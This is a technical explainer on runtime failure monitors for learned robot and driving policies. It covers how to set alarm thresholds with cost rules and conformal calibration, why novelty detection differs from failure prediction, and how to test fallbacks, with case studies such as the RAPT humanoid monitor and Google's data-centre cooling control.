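A true-positive rate usually counts any alarm raised before a failed episode ends, however late. An operator needs to know the share of failures flagged early enough for the fallback controller to prevent them. If a car needs two decisions to avoid a collision, an alarm raised with one decision left should count as a miss.

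Alarm times given as a fraction of the episode can hide that an alarm came after the damage was done. Suppose a robot knocks over a glass after 10 seconds, carries on until its 60-second limit and fails the task. An alarm at 20 seconds has an alarm time of 0.33, which looks early, but it comes 10 seconds after the glass fell. To count that alarm as late, someone has to record both when the glass fell and that the episode failed.

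## Where should the alarm threshold be set, and what should take over?

A lower alarm threshold catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but it also takes control from the policy more often when nothing is wrong. The right balance depends on what failures and handovers cost. Let p be the probability of failure from the current state if the policy keeps control, and p<sub>F</sub> the probability if the fallback controller takes over now. Let L be the loss from a failure and c the cost of a handover, such as staff time and delay. Keeping the policy in control costs pL on average, and handing over costs p<sub>F</sub>L + c, so the operator should hand over when

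$$(p - p_F)\,L > c$$

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a collision costs £5,000, calling in a remote driver costs £50, and the driver has a 1% chance of a collision. The operator should hand over when p is above 2%, because 1% + 50/5,000 = 2%. If the call cost £500, the threshold would be 11%. If the driver were as likely to have a collision as the policy, handing over would not be worthwhile however high p was.

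This rule compares handing over now with never handing over. If the fallback could recover just as well a second later, waiting may be better, because the next few readings may show that nothing is wrong.

### Turning scores into probabilities

To use the rule, the operator needs to know p, and most scores aren't probabilities. A distillation error of 0.03 doesn't tell the operator how often failure follows, and even a score between 0 and 1 may be far from the true rate. The remedy is to compare scores with outcomes. Suppose the operator runs 10,000 test episodes, records the score five seconds into each one, and lets the policy continue whatever the score. The results might look like this:

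| Score at five seconds | Episodes | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 9,410 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 1 to 2 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| 2 to 3 | 130 | 39 | 30% |
| Above 3 | 60 | 50 | 83% |

With a 2% limit on the failure rate, the threshold should be a score of 2. But six failures in 400 episodes are compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, so even 10,000 episodes aren't enough to determine whether the threshold should be 1 or 2. Taking ten readings per episode wouldn't give ten times as much evidence, because all ten would share one outcome.

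The operator has to collect these results before the monitor can intervene. Once the fallback takes over at every alarm, the operator can't see which of those episodes the policy would have failed, and so can't update the rows for high scores.

### When most alarms are false

In this example, 100 of 10,000 episodes (1%) fail. A threshold of 1 catches 95 of the failures and raises false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 successful episodes (5%), so only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real.

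Acting on the alarms can still make sense. Without a monitor, the 100 collisions would cost £500,000. With a threshold of 1, the five missed collisions cost £25,000. Each handover costs £50 for the call and another £50 on average because the driver has a 1% chance of a collision, so 590 handovers cost £59,000. The total cost with the monitor is £84,000.

Raising the threshold to 2 reduces the total to £74,000, even though the monitor misses six more collisions. Those six cost £30,000, but the 400 extra handovers needed to catch them would cost £40,000. The operator should therefore check whether the alarms just above the threshold are worth acting on, because they may not be even when the average alarm is.

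If the policy improves until only 0.1% of episodes fail and the monitor's error rates stay the same, 1.9% of alarms are real. That is just below the 2% limit, so the average alarm is no longer worth acting on.

A similar correction is needed if the tester deliberately chose difficult episodes. Suppose half of all test episodes failed, and half of those with a certain score failed. Episodes with that score were no more or less likely to fail than the average test episode, so if 1% of episodes fail in service, the failure probability at that score is 1%, not 50%. This assumes that the distribution of scores among failures, and among successes, is the same in service as in the test.

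### Four ways to set a threshold

Few operators have 100 recorded failures, so most thresholds come from clean data. Here are four common rules:

| Rule | False alarms under unchanged conditions | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of clean step scores | About 5% of steps, usually in far more than 5% of episodes | No limit |
| Highest score in M clean episodes | At most 1 in M + 1 episodes, on average | No limit |
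| Conformal calibration on episode maxima | At most the chosen share of episodes, on average | No limit |
| Tuning on expected faults | Depends on the balance the designer chooses | Measured, but only for those faults |

When the designer uses the highest clean score as the threshold, the false-alarm rate depends on how much data is available. It is at most 5% with 19 episodes and at most 0.1% with 999. More data can only raise the threshold, so the monitor may miss more failures. Conformal calibration lets the designer choose the rate and use extra data to meet it more precisely.

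Small departures from the conformal procedure matter when there are few episodes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a failure monitor that represents a robot's surroundings as a graph of objects. It uses an ordinary percentile without the M + 1 correction and describes its error level as approximate. With a 10% target and 50 clean episodes, an uncorrected rule takes the 45th smallest maximum as the threshold, which a new clean episode exceeds with probability 6 in 51, or 11.8%. With ten episodes, the probability is 2 in 11, or 18%.

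Römer and colleagues call a constant threshold based on episode maxima simple but conservative. *Robot-WATCHDOG* instead varies the threshold over time. It computes the average clean score at each moment, then finds each calibration episode's largest deviation from that average. The threshold at each moment is the average plus a high percentile of these deviations. Xu and colleagues use a similar band.

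Suppose clean scores average 1 while a robot approaches an object and 5 while it grips the object, and the chosen percentile of deviations from these averages is 1. The threshold is then 2 during the approach and 6 during the grip. A constant threshold would have to be about 6, so a score of 4 during the approach would raise no alarm. A time-varying threshold helps less if the robot sometimes starts late, because the deviations are then large even in normal runs.

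### Does it help to know the fault in advance?

Tuning the alarm threshold on expected faults requires someone to guess what those faults will be. Xu and colleagues show that one policy can fail in many ways, even in the simple task of putting a square on a peg. The robot failed to pick up the square, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted on the peg.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much it helps to guess correctly which problem a monitor will face. Their monitors had to reject wrong predictions from image classifiers, not policies. They combined three image sets, two networks and four monitoring scores, and tested each combination on nine problems, such as blurred images, unfamiliar kinds of object and deliberate attacks. In each of the resulting 216 cases, they tuned the threshold separately on four collections: normal images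 alone, normal images plus the problem to come, normal images plus the other eight problems, and normal images plus all nine.

Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on normal images and images with the fault that later occurred. Adding images with the other eight faults made the thresholds worse. When the tuning data didn't include the later fault, using normal images alone was better than adding the other eight faults on one measure of balance and about equal on another. Tuning on a range of generic faults therefore seems to be a poor substitute for knowing the likely one, though Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower set of related faults might help.

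They also tried the common rule of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions. This gave fewer false alarms than tuned thresholds but a worse balance between false alarms and missed errors.

These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, for two reasons. First, the classifiers were only 73% to 93% accurate even on normal images, which left many errors to tune on, whereas a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes provides hardly any. Second, one of the measures of balance, the g-mean, doesn't account for costs or how common failures are. It is the square root of the product of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. In the collision example, it is 0.95 for a threshold of 1 and 0.94 for a threshold of 2, so choosing by g-mean would select the threshold that costs £10,000 more.

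Thresholds set using the other measure, F1, rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials. This was before Dang and colleagues balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions in the tuning data.

### What a 5% bound leaves out

The conformal bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular monitor can violate it. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports that many individual predictors violated it. For a threshold based on 99 clean episodes and a 5% target, about 44% of possible calibration sets give a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

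An operator with only one calibration set can allow for this by taking the 98th smallest maximum instead of the 95th. The chance that the true rate is above 5% then falls to about 4%, but the higher threshold will miss more failures. The 2022 paper favours a different technique, PAC-Bayes, in which the designer chooses how small the share of bad predictors should be.

The bound is also an average over different kinds of episode. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, warn that accurate predictions in common situations can make up for poor ones in rare situations. Suppose a car goes straight on in 95% of runs and turns left in the other 5%, and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 1% for straight runs and 81% for left turns. The overall rate is still 5%, even though the monitor is useless for left turns.

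One solution is to calibrate each manoeuvre separately. A generative model produces many possible futures from the current state, and a classifier sorts them by manoeuvre. For each manoeuvre, the monitor gives a calibrated range for how well the car will satisfy a safety rule. In four case studies, these ranges were much narrower than a single range for all manoeuvres. The drawback is that this takes a lot of data. For a false-alarm target of 5%, the operator needs at least 19 clean episodes of each manoeuvre, so if one run in 20 includes a left turn, the operator needs about 380 runs.

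To limit missed failures, the operator needs recorded failures, much as the designer of the power-grid gate used recorded bad states. An operator with 19 failures could take the highest score each one reached while there was still time to intervene, and set the threshold just below the lowest of these 19 values. A new failure of the same kind would then have at most a 5% chance of going undetected. If this threshold is lower than the one needed to limit false alarms, no threshold can provide both guarantees, and the operator must find a better score or accept more errors. Both guarantees hold only while conditions stay the same.

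### Waiting for evidence to build up

Calibrating on episode maxima accounts for repeated checks by raising the threshold, which makes small faults hard to detect. A cumulative sum, like the one in DEXTER+C, can detect a small fault that lasts. At each step, the monitor adds the score minus an allowance a to the sum, resets the sum to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold h.

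Suppose clean scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of 500-step episodes. With a = 0.5, the approximate average delays are:

| Alarm rule | Fault raises the mean score by 1 | Fault raises the mean score by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single score above 3.71 | 300 steps | 1.6 steps |
| Cumulative sum above 7.3 | 15 steps | 2.6 steps |

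The smaller fault adds an average of 0.5 to the sum at each step, so the sum takes about 15 steps to reach 7.3. The single-score rule raises an alarm only on a high reading, which is rare with this fault, so it may miss the fault altogether. For the larger fault, the single-score rule is about one step faster. An operator could run both rules and set each to produce half of the acceptable false alarms.

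Fifteen steps may still be too long. If the warehouse robot travels at 1 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, it covers 1.5 m in that time. Real scores tend to stay high or low for several steps, so the sum will reach 7.3 by chance more often than calculated. The operator should set h from the highest sums in clean episodes.

Published detection delays can also be misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* averages detection time only over the failures that the monitor flags, and warns that a monitor can look fast if it flags very few episodes or flags all of them immediately.

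### Handing over to an expert the agent has never met

The cost rule assumes that the operator knows how well the fallback performs. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, in which an agent must decide when to use an expert that was never present in training. The agent, called the novice, has mastered its training tasks and now faces harder ones. At every step, a coordination policy chooses whether the novice or the expert acts, so control can pass to the expert and back again. The policy can use the novice's internal computations but not the expert's. The later journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this problem YRC-0 (YRC stands for "yield and request control").

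The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In one grid world, the novice learns to find a key and open a door on a 5×5 grid, then has to do the same on an 8×8 grid. The robot arm has to handle new shapes and colours. The experts are policies trained on the harder tasks or, for the robot arm, hand-written programs.

Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty from the return for every step the expert acts. The penalty is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. For example, if the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each step of help loses 0.05 points. If α is 1, leaving every step to the expert earns about zero. They measure the return at several values of α and use the area under the curve as the score.

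Danesh and colleagues choose a threshold without the expert or the harder tasks by simulating the situation. They train a weaker version of the novice, for example with 10 demonstrations instead of 100, and use the real novice as its expert on the training tasks. They try thresholds at every tenth percentile of the weak novice's confidence scores and keep the one that earns the most reward. They need to know something about how badly the real novice does on the harder tasks so that they can make the weak one comparably bad. They left out environments where they couldn't match the two, and the method worked poorly in many of those.

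The comparison covered 23 methods. Some used the novice's confidence in its chosen action, and others used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data in a learned representation. The simplest called the expert at random, with a probability that was chosen in the simulated tests and did not depend on the situation.

No method had the highest average score in more than three of the 19 environments. Random calling surprisingly beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Methods that used the simulated tests had the highest average in 14 environments, and methods that didn't use them had it in the other five. These counts ignore the size of the lead.

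Choosing the threshold with the real expert and the harder tasks gave little improvement in most environments, but a coordination policy trained directly on the harder tasks with the expert did much better in 10 of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the scores, because even the best threshold on a poor score gives poor decisions. The success of random calling also suggests checking whether any monitor does better than handing over equally often at random.

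### What the fallback inherits

An expert fallback that performs well from a normal start may do badly when it takes over partway through the policy's mistake. In the cost rule, p<sub>F</sub> is therefore the fallback's probability of failure from the state in which it takes over, not from a normal start. A tester can measure this by repeatedly running the policy until the monitor raises an alarm, handing control to the fallback, and counting how often it fails.

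The benefit of handing over also changes as danger approaches. Five metres from the ice, the warehouse robot might have a 40% chance of a collision under its policy and a 1% chance under the remote driver. Once the wheels slip, the chances might be 90% and 85%. An alarm raised then is much more likely to be right than one raised five metres from the ice, but handing over lowers the chance of a collision by only 5 percentage points instead of 39.

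The fault that causes the alarm can also impair the fallback. Suppose the fallback is to brake, as it was for the simulated truck, and the robot can brake at 2 m/s² on a dry floor but only 0.2 m/s² on ice. From 1 m/s, it stops in 0.25 m on the dry floor and 2.5 m on the ice. If a broken camera triggers the alarm, a fallback that uses the same camera is no safer than the policy. The tester therefore has to try the fallback under the faults the monitor is meant to detect.

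Stopping isn't always safe either. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and one that hovers will eventually run out of power. A program that controls a drug supporting a patient's blood pressure can't simply stop the infusion. In cases like these, the fallback has to keep the system under control until it reaches a state where stopping is safe.

A human fallback needs time to understand the situation. If a remote driver takes five seconds to respond, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels five metres in that time. A simple program can slow the robot as soon as the alarm sounds, while the driver takes over. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated experts may not reflect how much people vary, and that the real cost of help can change with time and circumstances. For example, a driver who is already handling another robot's alarm will take longer to respond, so the operator needs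 to measure p<sub>F</sub> with the same number of robots per driver as there will be in service.

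## Does an alarm about unfamiliar conditions mean that the policy will fail?

An episode can be familiar or unfamiliar, and it can end in success or failure, so there are four cases. A detector of unfamiliar conditions separates only the first pair. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the warehouse robot makes 1,000 runs in familiar conditions and 100 in shifted ones, and that a detector raises an alarm in every shifted run and in no others:

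| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no alarm | 30 | 970 |
| Shifted, alarm | 20 | 80 |

The detector identifies shifts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for predicting failure is only 0.66. It catches 20 of the 50 failures (40%), and 20 of its 100 alarms (20%) precede a failure. Better shift detection wouldn't improve these results, because the 30 missed failures happened in familiar conditions, like those in the tight doorway, and the 80 harmless alarms came from real changes, like the yellow paint.

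The alarm is still informative, because the robot fails in 20% of runs with an alarm and 3% of runs without one. If calling the remote driver costs £500, the cost rule gives a threshold of 11%, so the operator should hand over at every alarm, even though the robot wouldn't fail in four out of five of those runs. If the call costs £50, the threshold is 2%, so the operator should hand over even when there is no alarm.

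These figures depend on the shift and the policy as much as on the detector. If the shift is ice and the robot fails in 80 of the 100 shifted runs, the same detector catches 73% of failures, and 80% of its alarms are followed by a failure. If the developer retrains the policy until it fails in only 3 of the 100, the detector catches 9% of failures, and a run with an alarm is no more likely to fail than one without.

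### Haider's robot arm

Haider and colleagues studied this problem with the robot arm that carries a box to a target. Their strictest definition of an unknown event covers everything that the agent didn't encounter in training. This definition supports the strongest guarantees, but it rules out every new situation, including those that the policy would handle well.

Their other definitions depend on how similar a situation is to training. One compares single states by the distance between the lists of numbers that describe them. Another compares whole trajectories, which can give odd results. For example, a path shaped like a training path but farther away counts as less similar than a nearby path with a completely different shape. A third compares how the surroundings respond to actions. Further definitions use physical parameters such as friction, the meaning of a scene, the task or future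 reward. Future reward is probably the most closely related to failure, but the agent usually can't observe its reward after deployment.

They tested one detector for each of the first three definitions. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from the current state to the training states. The second uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, to predict the next few states, and its score is the prediction error. The third is PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models. All three used data from 100 clean episodes.

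The policy then ran for 100 episodes with each of five disturbances: a box twice as large in each dimension, a box 20 times as heavy, a sphere instead of a box, a box that started near the edge of the table, and a box that slid at 0.25 m/s. Without a disturbance, the policy had completed the task in 99 of 100 episodes and never dropped the box from more than 10 cm.

When the task was only to detect a disturbance, the three methods performed almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.90 for nearest neighbour and PEDM and 0.89 for the LSTM.

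Haider and colleagues then counted only the alarms that came early enough to prevent a drop. To find out how early that was, they repeated each episode that included a drop, starting from the same conditions. They froze the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until the drop no longer happened. The arm had to freeze an average of 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the disturbance. They set the alarm thresholds at the 99th percentile of scores from clean data.

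| Disturbance | Drops | Preventable drops | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, PEDM | Drops flagged in time, nearest neighbour | Drops flagged in time, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 83% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 10% | 43% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 58% | 81% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 92% | 75% |
| Sliding box | 68 | 27 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 18% | 29% |

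The two detectors were nearly tied on AUROC for the heavy box, but PEDM flagged four times as many drops in time. The arm's inputs describe position and movement, so the extra weight shows up only once the arm handles the box. PEDM is designed to detect an unexpected response. The nearest-neighbour detector did better on the box near the edge because the starting position was unusual. On average, PEDM flagged 65% of drops in time, the LSTM 55% and nearest neighbour 52%.

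All three also raised alarms in most of the disturbed episodes that had no drop: 81% for PEDM, 84% for the LSTM and 85% for nearest neighbour. Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is overly sensitive and not very specific. This may be partly because the thresholds limit false alarms per step, not per episode.

Whether these alarms were false depends on the definition of failure. With the large box, PEDM raised an alarm in 47 of the 48 episodes without a drop. But the robot completed the task in only 14 of the 100 episodes with this box, so it failed the task in at least 33 of those 47. With the box near the edge, however, PEDM raised an alarm in 46 of the 88 episodes without a drop, and the robot completed the task in at least 35 of those 46.

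The results also depend on the fallback. The percentages in the table appear to be shares of all drops, including those that freezing the arm couldn't prevent. Freezing the arm doesn't stop a sliding box, and 41 of the 68 drops happened no matter how early the arm froze, so no detector could have scored more than 40% on this disturbance. PEDM's 29% corresponds to about 20 of the 27 preventable drops. Over all five disturbances, PEDM flagged about 122 of the 151 preventable drops in time, or 81%.

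### The same problem in image classifiers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found a similar mismatch in networks that classify images. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and argue that a monitor should reject inputs outside this scope, whether or not they resemble the training data. In one example, increasingly large changes in brightness reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images don't become out-of-distribution at any obvious point. If the tester counts the first change as out-of-distribution, a perfect novelty detector would reject every image with that change, even though the classifier gets 80% of them right.

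They also simulated a perfect novelty detector by using labels that marked each image as familiar or shifted. They tested it in 54 cases, which combined three familiar image sets, nine shifted sets for each, and two types of network. The shifts were unfamiliar kinds of object, altered images and deliberate attacks. Even with unfamiliar objects, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. It missed more with altered images and attacks.

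The choice of target also changed the ranking of six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, rejects an image if the network's internal features fall outside boxes drawn around the features of the training images. It caught the largest share of classification errors but not the largest share of shifted images.

Guérin and colleagues suggest fitting the monitor only on the training images that the classifier gets right. For one network, this excluded 127 of 50,000 images. Across the 54 cases, the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were correct stayed at about 68%. The equivalent for a policy would be to leave failed episodes out of the monitor's reference data.

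The main argument applies to policies too, and two policies trained on the same task can have different weaknesses. But testing a monitor is different in control than in image classification, where the tester can immediately check each output against a correct label. A policy usually has no single correct action, and later actions may make up for a poor one, so the tester has to wait for the outcome of the episode.

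A robot may handle an unfamiliar object successfully, unlike a classifier, which can't be right about an object that isn't among its possible answers. For example, the robot arm in Haider's experiment carried the sphere to the target in 56 of 100 episodes.

The third difference is that a policy's actions affect its later inputs. After a walking robot falls over, it soon reaches states it rarely visited in training, so its novelty score may rise because it has failed. An alarm at that point detects the fall but doesn't predict it.

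### Why act on a novelty alarm?

One practical advantage of novelty alarms is that they need no recorded failures. Römer and colleagues needed only a few successful runs to train and calibrate their monitor. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced the failure predictor of that name, points out the drawback that this approach counts any deviation from successful runs as failure. A predictor trained on failures avoids this problem, but it may miss new kinds of failure.

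The other reason is that a test record covers only the conditions of the test. Three hundred runs without a failure on dry floors don't establish any limit on the warehouse robot's failure rate on ice. A novelty alarm warns the operator that the test record may no longer apply. That can be a good reason to slow the robot down or hand over control, even if the policy would have succeeded.

A novelty monitor that uses only the input can also keep working when the learned model fails. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The novelty monitor checked each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. Another checked the network's internal features. When the researchers added heavy noise, the network was wrong on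 82% of the images, and the novelty monitor rejected every image. The monitor of internal features rejected only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones.

The same novelty monitor did much worse in other conditions. In heavy fog, the network was wrong on only 29% of the images, but the monitor rejected 94% of its correct outputs. On the test images without added corruption, it rejected about 20% of the wrong outputs and 19% of the correct ones, hardly better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejections acceptable when the corruption is rare, but they still conclude that the monitored system isn't available often enough for safety-critical use.

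Unnecessary alarms can have a much larger effect on a whole system than on single images. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, using 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped in front of a car. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors on individual images, and unnecessary alarms affected only 6.5% of images. But it prevented only about four of eight accidents and reduced the time spent driving by 80%. In this simulation, the car stopped at the first alarm and didn't start again, so one unnecessary alarm could end a drive.

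Operators may also start to ignore alarms if harmless ones are frequent. In the warehouse example, if they ignored half of all alarms, they would respond to about 10 of the 50 failures instead of 20.

An operator can reduce harmless alarms by testing the conditions that cause them. If the robot completes 59 runs over the yellow paint without a failure, its failure rate there is probably below 5%, by the formula for clean test runs. If that rate is acceptable, the operator can add those runs to the monitor's reference data. The runs over paint don't justify raising the threshold for all unfamiliar conditions, because they provide no evidence about ice.

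### Checking a monitor against failures

The tester should define failure before choosing a monitor or a threshold, and should record when each failure happens. If several outcomes matter, such as dropping the box and not completing the task, the tester should record them separately.

The next step is to run the policy with the monitor recording its scores but unable to intervene, as in the tests of SMARLA, where each episode continued after an alarm. These runs should include familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and the results should fill in all four cases of the table. The matched-time comparison is a fairer test of shift detection, but it can't replace these runs because it doesn't measure whether the policy fails.

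The tester also needs enough failures. If a monitor catches 20 of 50 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 26% to 55%. Adding successful runs makes the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise but leaves this interval unchanged.

#### Holding out whole types of fault

The data used to design the monitor and choose its threshold should leave out some types of fault. If the tester divides episodes at random, every type of fault will appear in both the design data and the test data, and the result will be weak evidence of how well the monitor detects a new type. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot policies that act on images and language, uses a stricter test. It trains failure detectors on two of four types of noise, tests them on the other two, and repeats this with three different splits.

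Testers should keep closely related faults together when they divide faults into those used to design the monitor and those held out to test it. For example, designing a monitor with a sudden increase in the robot's movements also helps it detect a gradual increase. Testers should also report results for each held-out type of fault, because an average can hide a fault that the monitor never detects.

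#### Turning intervention on

The tester then repeats the episodes from the same random seeds, with the fallback taking over at each alarm. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes this kind of replay as a way to measure both avoided failures and unnecessary interventions. If the simulator is fully reproducible, the two versions of an episode are identical up to the first alarm, so the tester needs to rerun only the episodes that had one.

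Here is how the results might look for the warehouse robot, again with invented numbers:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Failures without intervention | 50 of 1,100 runs |
| Failures caught by an alarm | 20 |
| Failures prevented | 14 |
| Failures caused by the fallback | 4 |
| Failures with intervention | 40 of 1,100 runs |
| Share of time under policy control | 95% |

The monitor caught 40% of the failures, but the full system had only 20% fewer failures. In six of the runs with a correct alarm, the fallback took over too late or failed anyway. In four other runs, the fallback took over and failed when the policy would have succeeded. Guerin and colleagues describe how this can happen with a drone that has to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects every landing site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a good site can make the landing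 more dangerous.

Repeating the same runs also makes small effects easier to detect. In the example, the outcome changed in 18 runs, 14 times for the better. If intervention made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Without matched runs, the tester would need about 7,500 episodes with intervention and 7,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the same reduction. A real machine can't repeat a run exactly, but the tester can turn intervention on or off at random for each run if the failures are mild enough to risk.

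A matched run can still mislead if chance affects what happens after the alarm. Suppose a pedestrian moves at random and happens to step aside in the second run. The fallback would then get credit for preventing a collision that the policy might also have avoided. To reduce this problem, the tester can restart the simulation from the alarm many times with different random events, with the policy in control in half of the restarts and the fallback in the other half.

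The fallback should take over at the actual time of the alarm. Haider and colleagues counted every alarm before the last useful moment as in time, but an earlier takeover can be worse than a later one. For instance, a frozen arm might end up in the path of the sliding box.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor that predicts collisions from the internal features and predictions of a learned driving system. When the simulated car braked to a standstill at each high-risk prediction, its collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is strong evidence that the alarms were useful in those scenarios. But the scenarios were all safety-critical, so the result doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The intersection study by Hoel and colleagues also compared collisions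 with and without its uncertainty rule.

#### Lead time and independently trained policies

The tester should also report how often the lead time (the time between the alarm and the critical event) was long enough for the fallback. The average lead time can be long enough even when some alarms come too late.

All these results come from one policy, and another policy trained in the same way may fail in different places. Episodes from the same policy share its behaviour, so they aren't independent evidence about the method. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats each trained policy, with its own runs and fitted detectors, as one observation. For one detector on a simulated running robot, the mean AUROC over ten policies was 0.877, with a 95% interval from 0.798 to 0.938, even though each policy was tested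 on many episodes.

The number of prevented failures may vary in the same way. Suppose a monitor prevents 28% of failures on average across ten policies, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between policies. The 95% interval for the average is about 17% to 39%. An operator who plans to use one frozen policy needs results for that policy, and should repeat the test after retraining it.

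## What criteria have been used where learned policies control real equipment?

Engineers have used quite different criteria for taking control away from a learned policy in humanoid robots and in cooling plants. A falling robot can damage itself within seconds, while operators of a cooling plant usually have several minutes to correct a mistake.

### A monitor for a humanoid robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, whose policies are trained in simulation and then control the real robot. A second neural network learns from simulated episodes what the robot's joint and movement readings normally look like. While the robot operates, RAPT compares every reading with the network's output 50 times a second. In most tasks, the network compresses the recent readings and reconstructs the latest ones. For walking at a commanded speed, a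 version that predicts each set of readings from the previous set and action worked better.

For each reading o, the network gives an expected value μ and a variance v. The score is

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi v) + \frac{(o-\mu)^2}{2v}$$

The second term gives an error more weight when the reading is usually steady. If a reading is 0.3 from its expected value, the term is 4.5 when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.3.

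RAPT raises an alarm if any single reading's score is more than five standard deviations above that reading's highest calibration score. It also does so if the average score over all readings is more than three standard deviations above its own highest calibration value. Checking each reading separately matters because many faults affect only a few readings. If there were 100 readings, a score 50 points above normal in one of them would raise the average by only 0.5. An optional check also raises an alarm when a reading is outside fixed limits. The robot responds to an alarm with a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement, depending on the situation.

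The designer can calibrate the thresholds on simulated or real runs. If simulated runs are used, alarms on the real robot show where it differs from the simulator. Calibrating on real runs stops constant differences between the two from triggering alarms, so the monitor can be used to detect new problems. But the monitor will also treat any fault already present during calibration as normal.

In the robot tests, Munn and colleagues calibrated on three normal one-minute runs. They then recorded 15 more normal runs of one to ten minutes and 63 runs with disturbances such as pushes, extra weight, motor failures and delayed signals. The LSTM-VAE in the table is a network that compresses and reconstructs sequences of readings.

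| Monitor | Disturbed runs flagged (of 63) | Normal runs flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation forest | 16 | 2 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| RAPT | 54 | 1 |
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |

RAPT was clearly better than the other three detectors. But Munn and colleagues compared only detectors they considered fast enough for this robot, and these didn't include PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models.

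The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. In simulation, Munn and colleagues limited false alarms to 0.5% of episodes, and at that limit RAPT detected 72% of disturbed episodes while the next best monitor detected 38%. They would need about 600 normal runs without an alarm to show that the real robot's false-alarm rate is also below 0.5%.

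The threshold rule doesn't provide this assurance either. For a single reading, setting the threshold at the highest score in three clean runs guarantees only that at most one in four new runs of the same length will raise a false alarm. With many readings, that bound no longer holds, because each reading is another chance for a false alarm. The margin of five standard deviations lowers the rate by an unknown amount. Munn and colleagues chose this rule over conformal calibration because the robot has many readings and rare but normal spikes. The one false alarm came in a ten-minute run, more than three times as long as all the calibration data combined, so a longer calibration might have prevented it.

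The main results don't show how many of the 63 disturbed runs would have ended in failure without the monitor, or how often its response prevented damage. The tests are therefore good evidence that RAPT detects disturbances on a real robot, but weaker evidence that it prevents failures. Munn and colleagues also acknowledge that the tests covered only one robot over a short period.

After an alarm, a language model can suggest a cause from 21 categories, using the readings that contributed most to the score. When it was also given a camera image, its top three suggestions included the right cause in all 16 cases tested. These suggestions could help an operator decide whether to restart the policy, but the model is not used to raise the alarm.

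### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that directly controls cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. Gamble and Gao don't say how the system calculates confidence or what cut-off it uses.

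The chosen action must then satisfy limits set by the data-centre operators and those of the local control system, which checks the action before carrying it out. If the learned policy breaks a safety limit, it automatically gives up control, and operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. The designers also restricted the policy to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

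At launch, energy efficiency was 12% better than its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system lost control, so these figures don't show how well the confidence rule worked.

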